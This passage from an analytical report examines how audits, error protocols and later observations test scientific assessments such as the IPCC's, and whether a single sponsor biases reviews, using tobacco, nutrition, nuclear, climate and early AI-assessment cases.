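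That verdict depends on a narrow definition of error. One of the 32 statements warned that rain-fed harvests in some African countries could fall by up to half by 2020. The auditors found that this figure came from a projection for dry years in Morocco, and they could not locate the original source. The authors had added it after the second draft, so no outside expert had reviewed it, yet it appeared on the most widely read page of the assessment. The agency recorded this as a major criticism, not as an error. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a frequent critic of the IPCC, had reason to call the report "considerably more hard-hitting than the press release" (Pielke (2010), in *Dutch IPCC Report Generally Useful, But Botches US Hurricanes*). He also thought the auditors had got hurricane losses wrong.

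The summary's table emphasized harmful effects. It listed African crops that would probably do worse but none that would do better, and it omitted likely gains for Russian forests. One chapter projected 3,000 to 5,000 extra heat-related deaths a year in Australia by 2050, although much of the increase came from a larger and older population. Martin Parry, who had co-chaired the working group, told the auditors that most of the important effects were harmful, and that people could take advantage of the good ones without help from policy. That is a reasonable way to choose what to warn governments about, but the authors did not explain this choice in the summary.

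The audit could not establish how accurate the 2007 report was overall. The auditors were policy analysts who checked whether its statements matched their sources, not whether the sources were right or whether authors had overlooked better ones.

### The InterAcademy Council's review

In early 2010 the IPCC's leaders decided to ask for an independent review of how their organisation worked. Its secretary wrote to governments about the proposal on 16 February, and environment ministers discussed it at a UNEP meeting in Bali. On 10 March the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Pachauri, signed the request to the InterAcademy Council. According to the IPCC's *Comments on the Report on Climate Change Assessments* (2010), the chair and secretary also helped set the terms of reference.

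UNEP, one of the IPCC's two parent organisations, funded the InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC through a $950,000 contract. The WMO, the other parent organisation, and seven member governments (Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States) contributed additional money. The people under review had also helped to write its questions, but the InterAcademy Council's board chose the twelve committee members from nominations by national academies. The economist Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton, chaired the committee.

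The committee met three times between May and July, in Amsterdam, Montreal and near London. It heard from IPCC officials and from critics including Pielke and the climatologist John Christy, and published a questionnaire that anyone could answer. More than 400 people contributed. Both monitors who oversaw the outside review of the committee's draft sat on the Council's own board. The committee did all its work in about four months because governments needed the report by 30 August to discuss it in October.

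Shapiro's committee judged the process successful overall and did not examine the climate science. It used the glacier case to illustrate its criticism of review editors. It also found that IPCC authors often neglected the rules for sources outside peer-reviewed journals. They were supposed to flag unpublished or unreviewed material, but the committee found few cases in which they had. Sources other than journal articles are hard to avoid. An analysis of the 2001 report found that journal articles made up 84% of references in Working Group I, 59% in Working Group II and 36% in Working Group III.

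The committee's sharpest criticism concerned how Working Group II had expressed uncertainty. The group had claimed "high confidence" for statements with little evidence behind them, such as the one on African harvests. Other statements were too vague to be proved wrong. For example, the summary expressed "very high confidence" that nearly all European regions would be "negatively affected by some future impacts" of climate change, without saying when or by how much. The committee recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, which would also let readers check the forecasts later.

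Governments changed many of the IPCC's rules in response. Besides the leadership reforms, they endorsed new guidance on uncertainty in 2011, and the working groups began training review editors.

### The error protocol

The review discussed corrections without formally recommending anything about them, but governments adopted a procedure in May 2011. Under the protocol in IPCC (2011), anyone can report a possible error to the secretariat, which passes it to the current co-chairs of the working group concerned. The co-chairs and their bureau decide whether to act. If the chapter's authors agree that they made a mistake, they draft an erratum for the bureau to approve. Staff can correct a misprint, but a change to a summary for policymakers needs approval from governments or the executive committee.

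If the authors deny the error, the co-chairs appoint a small group to examine it. A disagreement at that stage goes to at least three experts who worked on neither the old report nor the current one. If the disagreement persists, the IPCC posts a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claim and leaves the question to a future assessment. A disputed case can pass through four two-month deadlines, so it may take eight months before anyone drafts a correction.

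The protocol covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Nobody can use it to add later research (IPCC, 2024). This keeps errata separate from scientific progress, but a reader of a ten-year-old chapter gets no warning that its findings are out of date. Claimants cannot appeal if the co-chairs and bureau agree to dismiss a claim, and the public cannot see the system that tracks claims. The Dutch agency had proposed a public website for reporting errors, after running one for a month during its own audit. It received 40 submissions and found the work manageable.

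The IPCC does use the procedure, and its *Errata* page lists corrections for all three working group reports and all three special reports of the sixth cycle. Some corrections came very late. The IPCC corrected its 1995 assessment in 2012 and its 2005 report on carbon capture in January 2023.

### Did the warming projections hold?

An assessment body can follow its procedures perfectly and still produce a wrong forecast. Forecasts of global temperature are the easiest to test because global temperature is a single number with a long record.

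A projection can go wrong because the climate responds differently from the model, or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated the two. They divided the warming in each projection by the change in forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre:

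response = change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

Suppose a model projected 0.9 °C of warming from 1.8 watts of forcing, and the world warmed by 0.6 °C after 1.2 watts. The temperature forecast was 50% too high because the emissions used in the model were too high. The model's physics was right, since the response was 0.5 °C per watt in both cases.

They tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once they allowed for the difference in forcing. Only four of the 17 came from IPCC reports, so the result is mostly about climate models in general. For those four, an earlier comparison that Hausfather wrote for Carbon Brief in 2017 gives the errors in the rate of warming from 1970 to 2016:

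| IPCC report | Projected warming compared with observations |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 17% too high |
| 1995 | 28% too low |
| 2001 | 14% too low |
| 2007 | 8% too high |

The apparent improvement may not reflect better prediction, because the comparison starts in 1970 for every report. By 2007 most of the period had already passed, so the modellers had far less left to predict. Later reports are too recent for a fair test. The fifth assessment projected average temperatures for 2016 to 2035, and that period has nine years left.

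### Do assessments lean towards caution?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to understate bad news. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and a false alarm can hurt a researcher's reputation more than too mild a warning. The argument mainly concerns Working Group I. Brysse and colleagues accept that overestimates also occur, though less often.

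The models used for the 2007 report underestimated the loss of Arctic sea ice. Between 1953 and 2006, the area left each September shrank by almost 8% a decade, about three times the models' average. Past reports also appear to have underestimated sea level rise. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) found that the sea was rising 60% faster than the central projections of the 2001 and 2007 reports. The 2007 report's upper figure of 59 centimetres left out faster melting of the ice sheets. The 2013 report included an estimate for it and gave a range of 52 to 98 centimetres under high emissions.

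The IPCC's sea-level projections have erred in both directions. In 1990 it expected about 20 centimetres of rise by 2030 if emissions continued unchecked, or roughly 5 centimetres a decade, but satellites have measured between 3 and 4 centimetres a decade since 1993. Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*, tested the mid-1990s projection of almost 8 centimetres over the next thirty years and found that the sea rose about 9. The total was close partly by luck, since the projection underestimated melting from ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres and must have overestimated other contributions. The projections in the next two reports were too low.

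Some temperature projections were also too high and others too low. Most of the faults that the 2010 audits exposed in Working Group II's report exaggerated the harm. Its authors may have been under a different pressure, since they were choosing which dangers governments most needed to hear about. The evidence supports the claim that IPCC authors have tended to underestimate processes they could not yet model well, especially ice sheets, but it does not establish a general bias towards caution. A government planning sea walls should consider what a projection leaves out as well as its upper limit.

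### What the next report corrects

A new assessment can revise judgements that were reasonable at the time, as well as the mistakes that an erratum would correct. In 2007, for example, the IPCC said that droughts had likely become more common in many regions since the 1970s. In its 2013 report, it said that the earlier conclusion about a global trend was probably overstated, and expressed low confidence in such a trend.

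UNSCEAR revised its radiation dose estimates for Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear plant that released radioactive material after the tsunami of March 2011. In its first full report, published in 2014, UNSCEAR estimated that one-year-olds evacuated from nearby towns had received average thyroid doses of up to about 80 milligray, and said that thyroid cancer could in theory increase among the most exposed children. In its update, published in 2021, it cut the highest average to about 30 milligray and considered a detectable increase unlikely.

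When UNSCEAR revised its 2014 estimates of radiation doses from the Fukushima accident, it had better measurements and knew more about what people had eaten. It also allowed for the iodine-rich Japanese diet, which reduces how much radioactive iodine the thyroid absorbs. Where data were missing in 2014, it had used assumptions that tended to make the doses too high. Screening has found more than 200 thyroid cancers among people who were children in Fukushima at the time of the accident. UNSCEAR attributes this number to sensitive ultrasound, which detects tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed, but some Japanese researchers and doctors' groups disagree. The same committee wrote both reports, so the revision is not an independent check.

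IARC has changed classifications in both directions. In 1991 it called coffee "possibly carcinogenic" because several studies had linked coffee drinking to bladder cancer. In 2016 a new working group reviewed more than 1,000 studies, found no consistent link, and moved coffee to "not classifiable". The earlier studies had probably not fully separated the effects of coffee from those of smoking, since heavy coffee drinkers often smoked. IARC raised diesel exhaust from "probably carcinogenic", its 1988 classification, to "carcinogenic" in 2012, after large studies of miners and other workers.

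Both changes took about 25 years, and such delays are a drawback of reviewing substances without fixed dates. With a regular cycle like UNSCEAR's or the IPCC's, critics know the date by which the body must reconsider the evidence.

### Has quality risen or fallen?

The IPCC's rules are stricter than in 2007, with an error protocol, trained review editors and clearer guidance on confidence. But the workload for reviewers and authors has grown. Between the first and fourth assessments, the reports quadrupled in length while the number of reviewers only slightly more than doubled, leaving little more than half as many reviewers per page. Since the fourth assessment, the number of comments per author has risen by about half.

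The number of errata is a poor measure of a report's accuracy, since a report can have many corrections simply because many people read it closely. The IPCC does not publish how many claims of error it receives or rejects. Comparing temperature projections with later observations is a sound test, but it covers a small part of what the reports contain. Nobody has scored the hundreds of statements about harvests, disease or the cost of cutting emissions in the same way, and many are too vague to score.

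Individual allegations are also weak evidence of whether errors have become more or less common. In *A Tip from an IPCC Insider*, Pielke accuses the panel of inserting a false claim about strong tropical cyclones into a later report outside the review process. A reader on Pielke's site disputed part of the argument, saying that a correction to the underlying study had not overturned its conclusions. Even if Pielke is right, this is one error in thousands of pages.

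Repeating the Dutch audit would provide much better evidence. The method is public, the sample is small, and a national agency finished the original audit within about six months of parliament's request. Auditors could trace 32 regional statements from the sixth assessment in the same way and compare the results with those for 2007. Until someone does this, there is no good basis for saying whether the IPCC's reports on climate impacts have become more or less reliable.

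## Whether a single sponsor changes what a review finds

A review has a single sponsor when one government, agency, company or donor pays all or most of its costs. The Dutch government paid for the audit of the IPCC's 2007 report, and UNEP financed the InterAcademy Council's review. Both sponsors had some reason to hope for a reassuring answer, but both reviews found real faults. In medicine and nutrition, however, where researchers have counted the results, reviews often reach the conclusion that suits whoever paid for them, although it is harder to tell whether the money changed the reviewers' views.

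### Seven points of influence

A sponsor can influence a review without touching its text. The table follows a review from the first commission to the next contract.

| Stage | What a sponsor can do | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask about the aspects that suit it and leave out others | The terms of reference |
| Authors | Pick people whose views it already knows | The names chosen, but not those passed over |
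| Deadline | Leave too little time for outside review, or time the report for a decision | The publication date |
| Evidence admitted | Supply unpublished data, or set rules that exclude some studies | The list of references |
| Editing | Suggest changes to drafts | Very little, unless the drafts come out |
| Publication | Hold a report back, or promote a one-sided summary | Nothing, if the report never appears |
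| Renewal | Make the next contract depend on this report | The payments, but not what the authors expect |

Most of what is known about how sponsors edit reviews comes from tobacco companies' internal papers, which became public after American lawsuits. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes a review that Philip Morris commissioned from a consultant. His first draft treated smoking during pregnancy and smoke around the baby after birth as separate risks. After the company's scientists commented, he played down the risk from smoke after birth. Secondhand smoke is estimated to multiply the odds of sudden infant death by 1.4 to 5.1, a range that overlaps with the one for putting babies to sleep on their fronts. The consultant made the changes himself, so it did not help that academics keep the final say over what they publish, as defenders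 of tobacco funding point out.

Governments can also edit a report years after it comes out. In 2026 the Trump administration planned to amend the fifth National Climate Assessment, published in 2023 under the previous president. *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (Climate.us, 2026) quotes experts who doubted that the amendment was needed or objective, and questioned whether it followed the government's own rules for influential assessments.

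### Who has a stake

A sponsor has a stake in a review if some answers would help it and others would hurt it. A cigarette company has a stake in a review of passive smoking. A government has one if it has already announced a policy that depends on the answer, but may have none if it only wants to know how high to build a sea wall. The US Congress rarely had a single preferred answer when it paid for the Office of Technology Assessment, since members of both parties sat on the office's board.

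A sponsor with no stake in the answer can still spoil a review by asking a muddled question or allowing too little time, but the resulting errors should not all favour the same side. Researchers can therefore look for the effect of a stake by collecting many reviews of one question and checking whether the conclusions favour the sponsors' interests.

### Passive smoking

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California studied whether reviewers' ties to the tobacco industry were linked to their conclusions about passive smoking. They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium papers, and found 106 reviews of its health effects published from 1980 to 1995. The abstract of their paper, *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, reports that 39 of the reviews found passive smoking not harmful, and that authors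 with tobacco industry affiliations wrote 29 of those 39. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, those 29 made up 94% of all the reviews by affiliated authors, who must therefore have written 31. By subtraction, unaffiliated authors wrote the other 75 reviews, 10 of which found passive smoking not harmful.

| | Not harmful | Harmful or undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
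| Authors with tobacco ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Authors without | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 39 | 67 | 106 |

The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 (14.5) for authors with tobacco ties and 10 to 65 (0.154) for the others. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

14.5 ÷ 0.154 = 94

Barnes and Bero calculated an odds ratio of 88.4 after adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. None of those factors predicted a review's conclusion after adjustment for affiliation.

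Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as other authors to call passive smoking harmless (94% against 13%), not 94 times as likely, as the odds ratio of 94 might suggest. The odds ratio is also unstable because only two reviews by affiliated authors found harm. If a third had, the ratio would have dropped to 61. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio runs from 16 to 477, and even 16 would be a very large effect for this kind of research.

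### Sugary drinks and sweeteners

Tobacco is an extreme case, since the industry organised a long campaign to cast doubt on the science. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) covered only systematic reviews on a more ordinary dispute, whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Two researchers classified each review's conclusions without knowing who had paid for it, and they agreed in 93% of cases.

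The 17 reviews produced 18 conclusions because one reached different verdicts for adults and children. Authors with food industry ties found no clear link with weight gain in five of six conclusions, compared with two of twelve for authors without such ties. The risk ratio was 5, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 19.

The difference between reviews with and without industry ties does not seem to be explained by older reviews having weaker evidence against sugary drinks to work with. In the study's list, all six reviews with ties appeared between 2007 and 2011. Five of the six reviews without ties from those years found that sugary drinks contributed to weight gain, compared with one of the six with ties, so the ratio is still 5 when the comparison is limited to the same period.

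The one exception among the industry-linked reviews was funded by an institute for water research, which had no obvious reason to defend sugar. All five reviews with ties to sugar or soft drink interests found no clear link.

*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* covered 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks help people control their weight. All four reviews paid for by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, and all four paid for by competing industries reached unfavourable ones. Conclusions also differed by authors' conflicts of interest. Of the reviews by authors with food industry conflicts, 18 of 22 were favourable, compared with 1 of 9 by authors without any. The original abstract misprinted the second figure as 4 of 9, and *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020) fixed it.

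These samples are tiny, but the competitor-funded reviews are useful evidence. The errors change direction depending on which product the sponsor sells, which carelessness alone would not explain.

### Conclusions and numbers

A sponsor might affect a review's estimates or only the conclusions drawn from them. In 2006, Anders Jørgensen and colleagues compared meta-analyses supported by drug companies with Cochrane reviews of the same drugs for the same diseases. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate. Cochrane is a network that produces medical reviews by a standard method and bars industry support for them. The two sets estimated similar benefits on average, but all seven industry-supported reviews that drew a conclusion recommended the new drug without reservations, and none of the Cochrane reviews did.

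*Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, a follow-up two years later, was less clear-cut. It found that 40% of industry-supported meta-analyses recommended the drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This time the drugs and diseases were not closely matched. The industry-supported reviews were also worse in that most did not report whether the trials they combined had adequate safeguards against bias.

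In 2007, Veronica Yank and colleagues examined 124 meta-analyses of drugs for high blood pressure to see whether it matters if one company or several are involved. Those with financial ties to a single company reported results no better for the drug than the rest, but their odds of reaching a favourable conclusion were about five times as high after adjustment.

*Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, a 2019 Cochrane review by Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, combined the existing studies. Reviews by authors with financial conflicts were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions (a risk ratio of 1.98 from seven studies covering 411 reviews). It was uncertain whether their numerical results also differed. The sweetener study did find a difference in results, which were favourable in 3 of 4 industry-funded reviews and 1 of 23 without industry funding, but four reviews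 are too few to settle the question.

A review's conclusions are easier to bias than its numerical estimates. Once authors have chosen which trials to include, a formula produces the estimate and anyone can repeat the calculation, but a phrase such as "safe and well tolerated" can't be checked that way. Hazard assessments consist largely of judgements in prose, which makes them vulnerable to this bias.

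Similar numbers also do not prove that the underlying data are sound, because sponsors pay for the original trials too. Another Cochrane review, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues in 2017, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. Even an honest, independent reviewer who combines such trials will pass on their bias. Regulators faced this problem with glyphosate, where manufacturers' tests and published studies gave very different results on DNA damage.

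### Buying opinions or finding them

None of these studies assigned sponsors at random, so other differences could explain some of the gap. A company can look for an academic who already agrees with it and might have written the same thing without the money. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* found that 75% of conclusions were favourable to screening when authors disclosed a financial interest, compared with 31% when they declared none. But conclusions also differed by profession. Among clinicians 63% were favourable, compared with 32% among public health researchers, a gap that probably has as much to do with training and daily work as with money.

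Comparisons between Cochrane and other reviews do not separate the effect of funding from the effect of method. *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic* points out that Cochrane authors follow rules that others do not, and so might be more cautious whoever paid them.

Poor disclosure, by contrast, probably hides part of the effect. Three-quarters of the passive smoking reviews did not say who had funded them, and 42% of the sweetener reviews did not disclose authors' conflicts. A study that relies on declarations will count some conflicted authors as independent. Snellman, Carlberg and Olsson (2023), in *Conflict of interest and risk of bias in systematic reviews on methylphenidate*, tried to avoid this by searching websites and other publications for each author's ties within three years of the review.

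For someone reading a single review, it makes little difference whether the sponsor swayed the authors or chose ones who already agreed with it. The distinction matters a great deal for safeguards, because a promise not to interfere with the text is a good defence against pressure on authors but does nothing if the sponsor chose them for their views.

All this evidence comes from companies with products to sell and from short reviews by a few authors. Governments have broader interests, and nobody has compared a hundred government-sponsored reviews of one hazard. The evidence on governments is limited to individual cases, and the most useful are those where a second body examined the same question.

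### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was and how many people it would kill. About 60 specialists worked on it under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The commission told Congress that it would draw on the study in its recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much nuclear companies have to pay after an accident.

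The team used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the parts and people that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch of the event tree gives the chance of that accident.

Multiplying the chances of failure is only right if the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of pump failures come from something that disables both at once, such as a fire, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. Engineers have to judge how common such shared causes are, often with very little data.

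The commission's regulatory staff reviewed the draft. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing wrote that it was optimistic about some consequences of an accident, but that the staff were in "substantial agreement" with its finding of very low risk. The final report came out in October 1975 under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the regulatory work that January. Its press release said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act two months later.

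Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, later said in the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that he had disliked seeing the study used to help pass that law. He also knew that many scientists were unhappy with it. After he wrote to the commission, it set up a review group in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The seven members included Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and critic of the study, and an expert from the electricity industry's research institute.

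Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the reactor study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but thought that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. They praised its method and called it the most complete picture available of the chances of an accident. Their harshest criticism was of the executive summary, which they considered a poor description of the report. Lewis told the commission that the summary was written as a public statement that reactors were safe. According to the 1975 press release, the study team had carefully considered all 1,800 pages of comments on the draft, but Lewis's panel found that the team had ignored or evaded some of the best ones.

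The commission accepted the criticism. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a policy statement, Hendrie (1979), which withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said that the commission no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. The commission told staff to send the panel's report to everyone known to have received the original study, and to include it whenever they distributed the study in future. It also wanted staff to make more use of the study's methods. Ten weeks later the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small loss of coolant and got worse because operators misread what was happening. The body of the study proved more reliable than the summary, because it had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers.

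The same agency paid for both the study and the panel that criticised it, so having a single sponsor cannot explain the difference between them. The panel had members with opposing views, a narrower task and a congressman waiting for the result. But its correction came almost three years after the vote on the law that the study was meant to inform.

### The Energy Department's five authors

In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This *endangerment finding* became the legal basis for federal limits on emissions. On 29 July 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind it, and on the same day the Department of Energy published a draft report on how greenhouse gases affect the American climate.

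Chris Wright, the energy secretary, chose five people to write the Department of Energy's climate report: the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin, and the economist Ross McKitrick. All had publicly questioned mainstream assessments. In a foreword reproduced by Curry (2025), Wright called them "a diverse team of independent experts" and said he had asked them to summarise the current state of climate science. According to the department, the report found, among other things, that warming seems to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that American policies will have an "undetectably small" direct effect on the global climate.

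The authors agreed to take part only if no official had editorial control, and they wrote that the government kept to this condition. McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, adds that the authors were "kept well away" from the EPA's work on the endangerment finding and never met the people doing it.

Emails disclosed in a lawsuit complicate this account. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes an Energy Department official who told the authors in April 2025 that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. The official had already sent them extracts from the Clean Air Act to help with "targeting your work". Other messages mention a rushed EPA deadline and an assurance that the agency would wait for the report and use it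 in its rule. The authors could also ask to join conversations with the EPA's lawyers.

The Environmental Defense Fund was one of the groups that sued, and it chose these quotations from a much larger set. None of them shows an official rewriting a finding, so McKitrick may well be right about editorial independence. But Wright had chosen the authors, so he had less need to edit the report. His department also set the question and relayed the deadline, and the EPA's proposal cited the draft 22 times before any outsider could comment on it.

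More than 85 scientists wrote a response of about 450 pages. They said the report quoted selectively, left out contrary studies and made simple errors. Carbon Brief asked scientists, including some whose work the report cited, to check it and counted at least 100 false or misleading statements. The critics' summary, posted by Dickinson College, notes that the report's authors had already published some of their ideas in scientific journals, where other researchers had examined them.

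Curry replied that the response "didn't land any strong punches" and that policymakers need to know when experts disagree. The second point has some merit, because large assessments can bury a minority view and a government can reasonably ask dissenters to make their best case. But such a report should say that it presents the case for one side, and Wright's foreword instead offered this one as a summary of the science.

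### The Academies' reply and the court case

The National Academies (2025) announced in August that they would review the evidence published since 2009 in time for the EPA's decision. *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* (Inside Climate News) describes this as a departure from their usual practice of waiting for an agency or Congress to request a study. The Academies paid for the review from two of their own endowments. *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the committee drew on more than 200 public comments and that more than a dozen reviewers read its draft.

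| | Energy Department report | National Academies report |
|---|---|---|
| Who initiated it | The energy secretary | The Academies |
| Who chose the authors | The energy secretary | The Academies |
| Review before release | Federal employees | Outside experts |
| Released | 29 July 2025, as a draft | 17 September 2025, as a final report |
| Main finding | Less economic damage than people commonly believe | Stronger evidence of harm than in 2009 |

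The Academies' report was also a single-sponsor review, as its critics pointed out. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, called the decision to do it "a blatant partisan act" and complained about private donors' money and some members of the study committee. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that opposes climate regulation, argued that nobody at the EPA had asked for the study and that the Academies were trying to influence a particular rule (CEI 2025). The second claim is hard to deny, since the Academies timed the report for the EPA's comment deadline. However, they depend heavily on federal contracts, so staying quiet was in their financial interest. Their finding also agreed with earlier assessments by the IPCC and the US government, but those assessments drew on much of the same literature and some of the same scientists, so the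 agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists had meanwhile sued over the way Wright convened the five authors. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the government to have a fair balance of views, hold open meetings and make their records public. The government argued that the authors' group was exempt because it had only exchanged facts with officials. In September 2025 the judge rejected this argument because the report recommended a new approach to climate policy (Young 2025). He wrote that calling it a mere literature review "borders on sophistry". He refused an emergency order, though, because the plaintiffs could still challenge the EPA's final decision.

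The court ruled on 30 January 2026. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, it declared the group subject to the Act and accepted that releasing the group's documents had remedied the harm. It dismissed the EPA from the case because it found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act. The court did not rule on the report's science.

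McKitrick defends the process as more open than the IPCC's, whose drafts are confidential. The department published its draft and invited comments from anyone, but Wright disbanded the group on 3 September 2025, the day after the comment period closed and two weeks before the court's first ruling. McKitrick says that conditions imposed by the court have since prevented the group's five members from answering the comments together. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist who helped to lead the critics' response, wrote in *The Fix is Still In* in November 2026 that one of the five had told him a revised version existed, but he expects little from it.

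Neither the Energy Department's report nor the Academies' report decided what the EPA did. When the agency repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, it argued that the law gave it no power to regulate these emissions, whatever the science showed. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* quotes a footnote in which the agency said it would not rely on the Energy Department's report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". The agency also set aside the Academies' report, because it considered the repeal a matter of interpreting the statute. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that the EPA still expressed concerns about the science of the 2009 finding but did not use them to justify the repeal. The criticism and the lawsuit may have made the Energy Department's report too risky to cite, but they did not change the outcome.

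### Two payers who disagree

One safeguard is to split the cost between sponsors with opposing interests. The Health Effects Institute, founded in Boston in 1980, studies how air pollution affects health. The EPA and the motor industry each pay about half of its core budget. Carmakers and regulators had spent the 1970s dismissing each other's research, and both wanted results that the other side would have to accept.

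Neither sponsor chooses the studies or edits the results. One committee of scientists selects and oversees the research, and a separate committee reviews it. The institute publishes the findings, whether or not they suit the sponsors, along with the review committee's commentary.

The institute's best-known test came after the EPA tightened its limits on fine particles in 1997. The agency had relied on two large studies that linked particles to early death, and industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised confidentiality to the people they studied, so the institute arranged for an outside team under the Canadian statistician Daniel Krewski to reanalyse the data. In the first study, death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, and Krewski's team got 28%. In the second, the original figure was 17% and the team got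 18%. The reanalysis made it much harder to claim that the original researchers had miscalculated, though the argument about the limits continued.

The institute has also published corrections that weakened its own findings. One of its largest projects had estimated that daily deaths in American cities rose by 0.41% for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. In 2002 the researchers found that a default setting in their statistical software had distorted the result. The institute had the new analyses reviewed and published them in 2003, with estimates of 0.27% and 0.21% depending on the method.

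Sharing costs works here because the payers want different answers. Several soft drink companies funding a review together have the same stake as one of them would alone. The arrangement also needs both sides to keep paying, and an industry that expects no new regulation has little reason to. It is easier to set up for cars, which have a few large manufacturers and one regulator, than for a hazard with no organised industry behind it.

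### The Academies' terms for agencies

Most National Academies studies have one federal sponsor, so the Academies rely on rules instead of a second sponsor to limit its influence. A section added to the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1997 bars agencies from using advice from an Academies committee that they managed or controlled. It also requires the Academies to publish the names of proposed members, let the public comment on them, keep the membership fairly balanced and make the final report public. Anyone with a conflict of interest relevant to the work may serve only if the conflict is unavoidable and the Academies disclose it.

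The agency does not choose the authors. These terms, together with the Academies' outside review of drafts, cover most of the points at which Wright's department influenced its 2025 report. They do not cover the choice of question, and their effect depends on how well the Academies enforce them. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the twenty people who wrote an Academies report on genetically engineered crops had financial interests, such as patents or research funding from companies, that the report did not disclose.

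The rules also cannot make a sponsor keep paying. In 2016 the Interior Department's mining office agreed to spend about $1 million on an Academies study of whether mountaintop coal mining harms the health of people living nearby. In August 2017, under a new administration, the department told the Academies to stop while it reviewed its spending. The committee had already held meetings in the coalfields, but it never finished the study. Although the department had no power to change the committee's conclusions, it prevented the committee from reaching any by ending the contract.

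The Academies can avoid this by using their own money, as they did for the 2025 climate study. But endowments also come from donors. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that the Academies had accepted about $19 million from members of the Sackler family, whose company made the painkiller OxyContin, during years when the Academies were also advising the government on opioids.

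## Three AI assessments of 2026 and their sponsors

Like the National Academies, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University has an endowment, so it can report without waiting for a client. It published its third report in November 2026. The UK government paid for the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, and three governments and a private fund supported the preliminary report that the UN's new scientific panel published in July. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel.

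| | AI100 | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Endowment from Eric and Mary Horvitz | UK government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Who picks the leader | Standing committee | UK government | Panel members, by election |
| Outside review of drafts | None in the founding plan | Experts, government nominees, companies and civil society groups | Wider consultation planned after the preliminary report |
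| Members' interests | No rule in the founding plan | Employers printed in the report | Members must disclose them, but the report does not print them |
| Who could end it | Stanford | UK government | UN General Assembly, or donors by not paying |

### A private gift to Stanford

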